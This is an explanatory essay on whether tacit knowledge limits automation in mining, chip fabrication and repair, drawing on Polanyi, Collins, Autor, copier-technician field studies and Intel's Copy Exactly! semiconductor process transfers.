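# Tacit Knowledge as a Bottleneck for Robots in Mining, Chip Fabrication and Repair

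## What tacit knowledge is and why it might block automation

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not put into words, either because it can't be put into words or because nobody has recorded it. Codified knowledge is what people have recorded in manuals, drawings, recipes, databases or code. Mines, factories and repair shops need both. Computers and conventional robots have taken over much of the work that people could codify. People have since argued about whether tacit knowledge will stop machines from taking over the rest or only slow them down.

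Michael Piore, a labour economist at MIT, came across the problem while planning his doctoral thesis. He meant to compare the blueprints and staffing tables that he assumed came with new factory equipment and that plants followed to install and run it. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, he recalls finding instead that a machine's designers or the vendor's staff got it running together with the plant's maintenance workers and sometimes its operators, and over time handed it on to workers with less schooling. Those workers ran the machine and often modified it to run more easily, but they had great trouble saying what they were doing. Piore thinks that they had come to understand the machine differently from its designers, and that some of what they understood may have been new to the world.

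That is one observer's account of many factory visits, and it includes no counts. Piore also cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, an example the economist Kenneth Arrow made well known. Productivity there rose by about 2 per cent a year for fifteen years, or roughly a third in total, without new capital investment. Arrow attributed the gain to learning by doing. The figure does not show what the workers learned or whether they could have written it down.

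### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who remarked in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving. Studying the theory of the car, however thoroughly, does not give someone the skill to drive. Another example is recognising a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd but cannot say which features they used.

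Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had drawn a related distinction in the 1940s between knowing *that* something is so and knowing *how* to do something. He argued that skilled action can't just be the application of facts one already knows, because that view leads to an infinite regress. If doing a job intelligently always meant consulting a rule first, a person would need a second rule to consult the first one well, since they could pick the wrong rule or apply the right one at the wrong moment. The second rule would require a third, and so on without end, so at some point the person must be able to act without consulting a rule.

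The regress also arises in practice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that no set of instructions is ever complete, and that people need tacit knowledge to use codified knowledge. For example, a maintenance manual that says to tighten a fitting until it is snug helps a reader who already knows what snug feels like.

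Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, became known partly for studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he admits that all his earlier writing on the subject had mixed together three different things, which he now separates.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert doesn't realise that a newcomer needs to hear it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences". For example, a technician might always let a pump warm up before opening the valve but never have thought to mention it.

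Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as a fitter's ability to feel that a bolt has started to cross its thread before it jams. Collins holds that people could in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit, and he counts building a machine as one way to do so. If he is right, somatic knowledge poses only an engineering problem for automation, though a hard one.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person gets it by living or working among the people who have it. Collins uses the example of a master baker, arguing that machines can take over much of the baker's work but can't judge how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is social. Plenty of industrial inspection seems similar, at least where the specification doesn't cover a case and somebody has to decide whether a mark on a casting matters.

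Steel-making may offer a larger case. According to an abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, Rodrigo Ribeiro studied three Japanese-Portuguese interpreters who had supported technology transfer from a Japanese steel company to a Brazilian one for more than thirty years. They had to become fluent in steel-making itself, which was easier because they worked close to the plant. The need for interpreters over so many years suggests that drawings and procedures didn't convey everything. It doesn't prove that the knowledge was collective, though, since new equipment and oversights would also have kept the interpreters busy.

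Collins says that people can in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that "as far as we can foresee" they cannot spell out collective knowledge. He means only that incremental steps from what we know now won't make spelling it out possible. He also points out that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel the same to the learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who knows. So if a newcomer had to stand next to an expert for six months, that doesn't show that the expert's knowledge couldn't be put into words. Much of what the laser builders lacked turned out to be relational.

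Other scholars dispute the scheme. *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both the definition and the name of the relational kind. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) challenges the collective kind, which Collins cares about most. He argues that Collins makes claims about collective facts but supports them with evidence that involves only social interaction, which is a different thing. The dispute affects whether machines could acquire collective knowledge. A machine might pick it up from enough exchanges between individuals if the knowledge consists only of such exchanges. If a community holds it in some stronger sense, the machine would have to become a participant in that community, and nobody knows how to arrange that.

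### Four reasons why know-how goes unwritten

Asking why a job's know-how isn't already written down helps in deciding whether to automate the job. There seem to be four main reasons.

Know-how sometimes stays tacit because nobody can put it into words, as with the fitter's feel for the thread. Sometimes nobody bothered to write it down, because writing takes time and the people who needed to know were in the same room. Sometimes a firm or a worker keeps it secret. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins a secret is tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and whoever keeps it may well have written it down. Know-how can also be specific to one machine or site. Piore's operators altered their equipment as they learned it, so part of what they knew applied only to the altered machine, and a general manual would have been wrong.

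A camera, an interview and a contract are the obvious remedies, and they work on different reasons.

| Why it is unwritten | Camera | Interview | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say it | Partly: it records the movement, but not the force or the reason | Hardly at all | Buys the expert's time, but not proof that the skill has passed |
| Nobody bothered | Yes, if the moment is in view | Yes, if the interviewer knows what to ask | Yes, by paying for the writing |
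| Somebody keeps it secret | Only with the owner's consent | Only with the owner's consent | Yes, at a price |
| It holds for one machine or site | Yes, for that machine | Yes, for that machine | Buys access, one site at a time |

Interviews are less effective than they seem, even at recovering knowledge that people have simply neglected to explain. With mismatched saliences, the expert doesn't know what the newcomer is missing, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. A camera avoids this problem because it records the pump warming up whether or not anyone thinks that step is important.

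Tacit knowledge is also hard to trade by contract, a problem Ide builds into an economic model. An outsider can see that an expert is productive but cannot check whether the expert has passed on the know-how, so no court can enforce a promise to do so. A lender can't repossess a skill either, so a novice without savings can't borrow to pay for good teaching. Instead, the novice works beside the expert in exchange for being taught, which is roughly what an apprenticeship is. A company that wants to put a retiring mechanic's skill into a robot also has trouble checking what has been passed on. It can buy the mechanic's hours, but it finds out only later whether it got the skill.

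### Autor's argument

David Autor, another labour economist at MIT, brought Polanyi into the debate about automation. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, starts from what it takes to write a program. The argument comes to this:

1. To get a computer to do a task, a programmer must understand every step and write the steps out as explicit rules.
2. For many tasks, the people who do them well cannot state the rules they follow.
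3. So programmers cannot get a computer to do those tasks.

Autor calls the constraint Polanyi's paradox. In this context, "routine" has a technical meaning. A task is routine if a set of rules covers it completely, however dull or demanding it is. Multiplication and payroll are routine in this sense, but breaking an egg over a mixing bowl isn't.

As I have set out in the list above, the argument has a gap.

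A worker's inability to explain a task is not enough to establish the conclusion, because an engineer might work out the rules without the worker's help. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error and can't explain how, but someone with the right equations can still build a machine that balances. Autor allows for this when he says that engineers cannot program a process that they, "or the scientific community at large", do not explicitly understand. So the second premise has to apply to everyone, not just the worker, which makes it true of fewer tasks.

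Engineers can also accept the argument and automate anyway by changing the task. Autor's example is the car windshield. Robots fit windshields on the assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones by hand. Replacement involves removing the broken glass, preparing the frame and fitting a new pane, and in 2014 Autor judged that this took far more adaptability than any robot of the time had. The glass is much the same in both places, but the factory's engineers control the position and condition of everything the robot touches, whereas a repair starts from whatever state the damage left.

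Autor calls this approach environmental control, and his examples include machines that people tended to think were clever. In warehouses that used robots from Kiva Systems, a company that Amazon bought in 2012, the robots carried whole shelves across a level floor, but people still picked every item off them. Google's self-driving car of the time relied on maps that engineers had prepared by hand, and it alerted its human operator when the road no longer matched the map.

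The World Economic Forum's *These are the jobs robots can't do* quotes Autor's 2015 restatement of the windshield case, in which he wrote that no contemporary robot could "cost-effectively" approach the adaptability required. "Cost-effectively" makes this a claim about price as well as ability, and the price can fall without anyone solving a philosophical problem.

The tasks that remain with people also tend to become more valuable. Autor points out that cranes and excavators replaced much digging and lifting, but a building site without construction workers still produces nothing. In the extreme case, where the failure of any one step ruins the product, making the other steps more reliable raises the value of getting the remaining one right. So a small amount of human work in an otherwise automated process can be a bottleneck for a large plant.

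Roboticists had noticed something similar in the 1980s. Hans Moravec observed that computers could be made to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Autor thinks Polanyi's idea explains why. People invented logic and arithmetic as formal tools for formal problems, so the rules were explicit from the start. Humans evolved the abilities to see, grasp and balance, so engineers have to reverse-engineer them. Wages and years of schooling are therefore poor guides to which industrial jobs will be hard to automate. Scheduling a plant's production may be easier to automate than threading a cable behind a panel.

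### What machine learning changes

With machine learning, the first premise no longer holds. Autor illustrates this with the problem of recognising a chair. A programmer's rule that requires legs and a back excludes stools, but loosening it lets in tables. A learning system doesn't need such a rule. It uses a large set of labelled pictures to find statistical patterns that separate chairs from other things.

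In 2014 Autor called the results inconsistent, and reported that some researchers expected such systems to be right on average but to miss many of the most important exceptions. He is much less guarded in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), where he writes that artificial intelligence overturns the stipulation that computers can do only what people explicitly understand. He adds that the learned rules stay tacit, so computers now know more than they can tell us. (Collins would object to "know", since he denies that machines have knowledge at all.) Because the rules are tacit, an engineer can't simply read through them to find the mistake when a learned system on a factory floor starts scrapping good parts.

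Robot learning trains a *policy*, the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. *Imitation learning* trains a policy on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the task being done, often by a person driving the robot remotely. Each recording pairs the sensor readings at each moment with the person's next action, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to that action. *Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. A *robot foundation model* is a large model that developers train on many tasks and many robots, then adapt to a particular job, hoping that what it learned elsewhere carries over.

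A robot can learn to push a connector into a socket without anyone writing down the angle, the pressure or the small wiggle that frees a bent pin. An operator can demonstrate the job, or an engineer can write a test for whether the connector is fully seated and let the robot practise. But the test partly restores the old premise, because somebody still has to specify what counts as success, which is easy for a connector but hard to put into words for Collins's baker.

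Some evidence suggests that examples can convey standards people fail to spell out, though it comes from texts rather than physical work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including accepted software changes, prize-winning papers and popular jokes. They compared models that scored each text against explicit criteria with models that also learned directly from the texts and judgements. The second group predicted the judgements better in all seven fields. In software the gap ranged from 8 to 28 per cent depending on the task, and gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in the judging, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. The researchers tested several other explanations but do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They also used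 judgements that already existed, whereas few repair shops have records of millions of graded repairs.

This leaves a narrower claim than Autor's original one. Tacit knowledge may still slow automation, but now because the examples or practice that robots learn from are scarce, incomplete or costly, rather than because someone must state the rules. This changes the relative importance of the four reasons why know-how goes unwritten. Polanyi's reason, that nobody can put the skill into words, matters less if the skill shows in movements that a sensor can record. Secrecy matters as much as before, since an owner who won't release a document probably won't release recordings either. Know-how specific to one machine may matter more, because a policy that learned on one machine could need new examples for the next.

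The supply of experts could also shrink. In Ide's model, automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately but can slow later growth, because fewer novices work beside the best experts. This result is theoretical and depends on several assumptions, including that novices learn only from the expert they work for. If it holds in industry, firms that automate the easy jobs first could end up with fewer people able to demonstrate the hard ones.

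How much the narrower claim matters is hard to settle from an armchair. The commentary that the World Economic Forum published in 2019 held that machine learning would only ever work in restricted environments, and that robots would pose no serious threat to employment for two generations. Three years later Autor found it harder to say what AI cannot do than what it can and will do. Neither had tested a robot in a mine or a chip plant. The questions that evidence could answer are more specific:

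- When people learn an industrial skill from one another, how much of it turns out to be sayable once somebody asks, and how much takes practice?
- When a company copies a working plant, do the documents suffice, or does production falter until experienced people arrive?
- How far does a machine get with the written knowledge alone?
- How many demonstrations or trials does a policy need before it is reliable enough for production, and how much of that carries over to a different machine or site?
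- What do recordings leave out, and what would it cost to capture it?
- Where machines already do the work, did they learn the tacit part, or did engineers redesign the job so that nobody needed it?

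## Field studies of how industrial skill passes between people

Two field studies examined how much of a skill people can write down. Collins traced physicists who were trying to copy a laser and asked what information they had to work from. Julian Orr, an anthropologist, followed photocopier technicians through their workday. Neither study took place in a mine or a chip plant, but both researchers observed the work closely enough to see which instructions failed and why.

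### Copying the TEA laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied attempts to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, but the laser needs a discharge spread evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, prevented arcs by firing the current across the tube in pulses too short for them to form. It had a laser working in early 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The device was fairly small and cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

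In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He got the names by asking at each laboratory who else was working on it. He then checked the list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations, and found no others. He interviewed people at all seven and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

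Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several people had tried. Every laboratory except Origin learned through visits, phone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, four involved someone spending a period at the source laboratory. Go-betweens didn't help unless they had built the laser themselves. Respondents twice told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

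The written sources failed for several reasons, one of which was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode then had too much inductance (opposition to fast changes in current) for the laser to work, because it was too long. People who had been to a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are, and one extra sentence would have supplied that information.

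A harder problem was that the experts often didn't know what mattered. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks the laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

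The British universities rarely talked to each other because they saw themselves as competitors. A common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. Publications were also incomplete. A member of Origin said that a published article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it.

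This reticence weakens the study as evidence about what documents can do. If physicists wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, the articles would be expected to fail as instructions. A better test had only just begun when Collins published, and he did not yet know the result. An American university laboratory had set out to build a laser from a newer article that gave scale drawings, coordinates, photographs, part numbers and directions for making a special cutting tool. Its staff began by phoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. Collins also acknowledges that he picked a field likely to suit his argument, since the laser was too new for anyone to have absorbed the relevant habits as a student.

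### Measuring the Q of sapphire

In the late 1990s Collins studied a measurement that, for about twenty years, only one laboratory in the world had managed to make. It was the measurement of a crystal's quality factor, or Q, which describes how slowly the crystal stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. At a frequency of *f* cycles per second, the vibration shrinks to about 37 per cent of its starting size in Q/(π*f*) seconds. The samples rang at around 40,000 cycles per second, so this takes about 13 minutes with a Q of 100 million and less than three with a Q of 20 million.

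Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A group at Moscow State University had long reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) records that teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

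To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and times the decay with a laser. Energy leaks out through the thread, its clamp, the contact between thread and crystal, and the remaining air. Nearly every mistake makes the Q look too low, and the experimenter can't tell from the reading which mistake it was.

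Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty suspension arrangements without getting a Q much above 20 million. When they finally emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't as good as he had told them. He returned in June 1999 with a different one, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million. A Glasgow physicist who had been there that week later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

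Collins interviewed the group and watched some of the work, and he describes what the Glasgow physicists changed.

| | Glasgow's earlier practice | Chekhov's practice | Would a sentence have done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pump for about two and a half hours before each run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for final measurements | Yes |
| Length of the suspension | Similar to that planned for a full-size detector | As short as possible | Yes, though a diagram in the Moscow group's book already showed a short one and readers could take it as schematic |
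| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Yes |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from his own nose or ear | For the substance, yes (the book mentioned pork fat), but only roughly for the amount |
| When to believe a low reading | After a morning of similar results | After days of tiny adjustments | Partly, by giving the number of runs |

Most of these are details that an expert might forget to mention or have no room for in a journal article. Judging the amount of grease comes closest to a bodily skill. One Glasgow physicist told Collins that too much made the thread wobble and too little made it stick and slip, and that he could "sort of tell" from the band of grease on the crystal. Skin grease also varied from person to person. The journal version, Collins (2001), quotes a notebook entry recording a switch from "George-grease" back to "Fred-grease".

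The Glasgow team may have learned most of the technique in 1998 but had only a poor crystal to use it on, so the story doesn't prove that the technique can only be learned through personal contact. The first visits clearly did lead the team to trust the Russian results. That trust formed after a few days in Moscow and lasted through months of failure. Without it, they might reasonably have concluded that sapphire didn't have such a high Q.

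### Copier technicians and the official fault charts

By 1984, Orr was at PARC, Xerox's research centre in California, studying the technicians who repaired the company's photocopiers. The writer Stewart Brand retells the research at length in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*. Orr took Xerox's three-week training course on the 1075, a copier that made 70 copies a minute, then went out on calls and listened to the technicians talk. He had been a technician himself, which the website For Work / Against Work lists as one of his book's strengths.

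Xerox gave its technicians Fault Isolation Procedures, which were charts of tests to run, where each result led to another test or to a part to replace. The charts left out the purpose of the tests and anything technicians had learned in the field. They also couldn't cover faults that first appeared after they were written, and such faults kept appearing. Xerox had designed the 1075 copier for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times that many.

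One story Orr recorded shows how written instructions could mislead technicians. Xerox had fitted a new circuit board that no longer burned out when there was a short in a dicorotron, one of four parts that control the electric fields used in copying. Instead, the machine shut down and displayed the code E053. That code had many possible causes, and its instructions listed various parts to replace, none of them a dicorotron. If a technician ran the machine to failure enough times, a second code, F066, sometimes appeared as well, and its instructions led straight to the dicorotrons. The man telling the story had spent four hours on the problem with a colleague, and his listeners learned the answer in about a minute over a meal or coffee.

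Technicians could put this know-how into words. It was missing from the manual because the fault was new and Xerox had no good way to get a technician's discovery to the people who wrote the manuals. Technicians shared such discoveries by talking with whoever was in the room, and this also worked at a distance. A Xerox district in Colorado gave two-way radios to five groups of technicians, who reported after six months that the radios helped with diagnosis, finding parts and training newcomers. The head office wanted the benefit measured in money, but nobody seems to have done so.

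Other parts of the job look harder to write down. Technicians taught customers to describe the machine's noises and to say where in the cycle a fault occurred. They also checked the wastepaper bin to see what the spoiled copies had in common. Misuse caused about half of the problems they dealt with, so a lasting repair often meant changing how a customer used the machine.

The fault charts were also less useful than documents can be. After the Vietnam War, the supply of technicians with military training dried up. Xerox planned to hire less skilled people, so it replaced documents that explained how a machine worked with ones that only gave instructions. Technicians kept using the schematics, which showed how the electrical and mechanical systems connected and let them trace causes themselves. This suggests that repairers need explanations, which Xerox could have printed.

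Orr doesn't count how many calls the charts handled well, a gap that matters for automation. Technicians told stories about strange faults and never about routine ones, so a study built on their stories will make the charts look worse than they were. Brand also sides firmly with the technicians and presents the managers mostly as obstacles.

### Eureka

Researchers at PARC spent years building an expert system, a program of written rules, to diagnose copier faults. When they showed it to technicians in 1991, the technicians called it ingenious but said it covered only faults they already knew how to fix. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, explain that technicians wanted help with problems that no standard solution fixed, and that they often invented their own. The researchers dropped the expert system and built Eureka, a database of the technicians' own tips.

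Each tip stated a problem, a cause and a solution. In one, the problem was a coated paper that jammed in a certain tray, and the solution was to load it with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught". Other technicians and engineers checked every tip before release. Xerox France offered to pay for tips, but the technicians helping to design the system preferred to have their names on the tips because they thought payment would encourage quantity over quality.

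The French trial is the closest this literature comes to an experiment. The developers, quoted by Brand, say they trained 40 technicians to use Eureka and matched them with 40 similar colleagues who didn't have it. After two months, parts costs and average service time were both about 10 per cent lower in the Eureka group, with no significant difference on Xerox's other measures, such as repeat calls.

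Other reports give different figures. destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* puts the French savings at 5 per cent of a technician's time when technicians used Eureka for diagnosis, and 5 per cent of parts costs. *Eureka!* (2000), a notice in the journal *Work Study*, gives savings of 10 per cent on parts and engineers' time across the rollout, and says repairs were 5 per cent shorter when technicians diagnosed with Eureka. In Canada, where the database held 1,900 tips on 76 products soon after its launch in 1997, Brand reports savings of 5 to 8 per cent. He says this matched France, which is inconsistent with the 10 per cent he gives for the trial. The true savings were probably between 5 and 10 per cent, though most of these figures seem to come from Xerox or from people who built the system.

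The trial measured what a national pool of tips added to the local pools that already existed, since the comparison group still had its breakfasts, phone calls and private crib sheets. The result therefore doesn't mean that only 5 or 10 per cent of a technician's skill can go into a database. Everyone who read the tips was a trained technician, and nobody tested how far Eureka's text alone would take a novice.

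Getting people to use the database also took personal contact. In France and Canada, respected senior technicians introduced it to their colleagues. In the United States, Xerox mailed CDs to field managers and left them to hand out the discs, and use spread very slowly.

### Would a robot need the expert?

Nearly all the learners in these studies were close to competent before they began. The people who visited laser laboratories were physicists, and Collins found that the number of visits they needed depended partly on the expertise their own laboratory already had. The copier technicians had spent years on older and worse machines. So a week with an expert covers only the last step of learning, and the studies did not measure the years before it. Piore cites Matthew Beane's observations of surgeons in training, who moved over several years from watching to assisting to operating. A robot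 without the general competence of a physicist or a mechanic would presumably have more to learn from its teacher than the Glasgow group did.

However, the original experts had no expert to teach them. Origin's physicists built the first TEA laser by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. The Moscow group chose its silk after other kinds gave worse results. Collins accepts that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and notes that a British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version. The British laboratory had contact with others, so its work is not clear evidence of independent invention. The sapphire research provides a better example. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication of the Moscow results, using tungsten wire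 in place of silk. Collins gives this only one sentence, though it bears directly on whether Chekhov's visits were necessary.

People can also learn from experts who aren't teaching them. Piore describes research by Natasha Iskander and Nichola Lowe on Mexican immigrants at building sites in Philadelphia. The workers secretly watched experienced American builders from a distance and interpreted what they saw using what they already knew about building in Mexico. A robot that learns from video would be attempting something similar, but without prior building experience.

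Contact with an expert seems mainly to reduce the number of trials, and the sapphire experiment suggests why that can be worth a great deal. The losses add up, roughly like this:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(clamp) + 1/Q(grease) + …

Suppose that the crystal alone would give a reading of 400 million, that a bad clamp alone would limit the reading to 20 million, and that the wrong grease alone would limit it to 100 million. With both faults, the experimenter measures 16 million. Getting the grease exactly right raises this only to 19 million, which the experimenter could easily dismiss as noise before going back to the old grease. Fixing the clamp instead raises it to 80 million. Someone who has watched the experiment succeed knows that the clamp is worth another day's work. The TEA laser is harder to get right, because it does nothing if the capacitor lead is too long, and changing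 something else gives no sign of progress.

A machine would have some advantages at this kind of search. The Glasgow physicists said that the main thing they had learned was patience, which a machine doesn't need to learn. But a machine can't speed up the apparatus. Even with Chekhov's shorter pumping time, a high-Q run takes about an hour and a half, so one rig could do perhaps fifteen a day, not counting the time needed to rehang the crystal.

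Once a robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy the policy to other robots, whereas each British laboratory had to learn to build the laser for itself. Long and expensive trials might therefore pay for themselves across many machines, if those machines are similar enough. They may not be, since Orr found that individual copiers from the same production line had their own quirks.

None of these researchers separated the effect of meeting an expert from the effect of more practice. Doing so would require giving two groups the same documents and equipment, letting only one group spend a week with an expert, and counting how many runs each group needed to succeed. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many runs a result took them the first time and how many it takes them now, but he conceded that this would look like weakness under the conventions of scientific writing.

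## Records from moving chip production to new plants

Chip companies keep records that come close to what Collins wanted from scientists. From the start of production, they track yield, the share of chips that work, and they have moved processes from plant to plant for decades. A company opening a new fab (a plant that makes chips on silicon wafers) can install the same machines and settings as in an existing one, but the staff and the site will both differ. If yield is lower at the new fab, something failed to transfer, but the cause could be the staff's inexperience or the local water.

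### How a fab makes chips and raises its yield

A fab builds patterned layers of insulating and conducting material on a wafer. For a typical layer, machines deposit a material, coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed and clean the wafer. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The wafer goes through this loop many times. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes mid-1990s processes as having more than a hundred steps, made up of hundreds of individual operations. Each machine follows a process recipe, which sets its gases, pressures, power and times.

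With so many operations, small errors compound. If a process has 300 operations and each leaves a chip intact 99.9 per cent of the time, about 74 per cent of chips survive all 300. At 99.5 per cent, only 22 per cent survive.

Line yield is the share of wafers that get through the whole process, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so:

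cost per working chip = cost of the wafer / (chips on the wafer × die yield)

A die yield of 80 per cent therefore makes each working chip 25 per cent more expensive than a perfect yield would.

Economists who study fabs usually measure learning by defect density, the number of defects per square centimetre of wafer. In the simplest model, defects occur at random and any one ruins a chip, so a chip of area *A* works with probability e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the defect density. For a chip of one square centimetre, cutting the defect density from 1 to 0.2 raises die yield, the share of chips that work, from 37 to 82 per cent.

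Some defects come from stray particles, and others from a step that went outside its tolerances. The second kind is a bigger problem in new processes, because engineers don't yet know all the right tolerances. They look for a pattern in the failures, guess which step is responsible, change a setting on some test wafers and wait for the results. These experiments tie up machines that could be making chips for sale. Even a single etching step is hard enough to tune that researchers have used one to test engineers against algorithms, and a fault may also come from two steps that each look fine separately.

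Appleyard and colleagues estimated how much low early yields add to the cost of a chip, using eight processes for making the same size of memory chip. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000 to process, or about $15 a chip before yield losses. One early producer's low yield added almost $14 to the cost of each working chip, compared with the plant with the best yield. The gaps narrowed over time, but some remained after three years.

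### Intel's "Copy Exactly!" method

In the 1980s, Intel's yields dropped whenever it moved a new process from development into production. Mike Splinter, then head of manufacturing, recalls in the company's technology journal (Intel, 1998) that the drop was predictable enough to have a name, the Intel U, after the shape of the yield curve. In one generation of chips, the second and third factories to receive the process made many changes to suit their own equipment and methods, then needed several months of task-force work to catch up. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and yields took about a year to match.

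The engineers were making improvements, which companies normally reward. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, Gasser (1998) reviewed one of these generations from inside Intel and concluded that "uncontrolled engineering innovation" could limit output while a process was moving into production.

Intel responded by banning most changes. Under "Copy Exactly!", engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, unless copying was physically impossible or a change brought an overwhelming competitive benefit. This covered gas flows, temperatures, pipe diameters, the number of bends in each pipe, software and circuit board versions. Both sites used the same documents for training and operation. In a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), Stanford University's technology ventures programme, an Intel executive says that the company's factories even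 share the same paint and tiles. He recalls that when he announced the policy, someone asked to vote on it, and he replied that they could but that his votes would outnumber theirs.

Engineers then checked the copy at four levels:

1. the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flow, pressure and power;
2. the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film;
3. test structures on the wafer that depend on several steps together;
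4. the finished chips.

If the results differed at any level, the engineers had to find and remove the cause instead of adjusting the process to compensate. For example, if a film came out too thin, running the machine for longer would correct the thickness, but the film might still differ in some unmeasured property that mattered fifty steps later.

Intel copied so many details because it didn't know which ones mattered. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode had once had a catastrophic effect, and barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had begun to affect results. A new factory that differs from the original in ten ways has 45 pairs of differences that might interact, while one that differs in three ways has only three pairs. When a fault appeared in the fine metal lines on one generation of chips, Intel's engineers went through the short list of known exceptions,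 looked for copying errors, and found within a week that someone had mistyped a recipe. Intel thought the search would have taken many weeks under its old approach.

The hose resembles the capacitor lead that kept builders of the TEA laser from getting it to work, except that people who had visited a working laser laboratory knew to keep the lead short. If nobody at Intel knew that the hose length mattered, it wasn't tacit knowledge in the usual sense, because no one had it. The original factory happened to have the right hose. So a company can reproduce an effect whose cause nobody has identified, if it has a working plant to copy and can still buy the same parts. This seems encouraging for automation, because copying doesn't require extracting knowledge from anyone.

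Exact copying helps much less with anything new. Intel warned against using the method while developing a process, because development requires experiment. A copied plant also has the original's weaknesses, and its staff still have to deal with faults that the original never had. Some things can't be copied, such as the mains voltage when the new plant is in Europe.

Intel reported that in the first generation to use the method, two new factories matched the development plant's yields from the start. These results are self-reported and compare one generation with another. Intel also set up joint engineering teams across its sites, so some of the improvement may have come from people talking to each other more. More than twenty years later, *Manufacturing Capital*, a section of Intel's annual report, still described new processes as "transferred identically" from a central development fab,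 so the company evidently thought the policy was worth keeping.

### Distance, turnover and the people who travel

Nile Hatch and David Mowery compared companies statistically, using data from a University of California, Berkeley, project that measured the performance of fabs around the world. The fabs made memory, logic and custom chips. The researchers tracked the defect density of new processes, including its starting level and how fast it fell.

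Hatch and Mowery found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) that yields improved through deliberate efforts to solve problems, not merely because a fab made more chips, and that assigning more engineers could speed up the improvement. New processes did better when the company had a dedicated development plant, when that plant was near the production fab, and when both had the same equipment. They concluded that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, and that a company effectively loses it when it moves the process to another plant.

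The researchers measured defects and only inferred the loss of knowledge. Being close to the development plant could help because engineers can walk over and ask questions, or because the two buildings have the same air and water. The effects were weaker for custom chips, and large differences between companies remained after the researchers accounted for how each managed its transfers.

Introducing new processes also made it harder to improve old ones in the same fab, because engineers stopped working on the old ones to debug the new processes. A company opening several fabs at once might therefore run short of people who can debug processes, even if it has plenty of operators.

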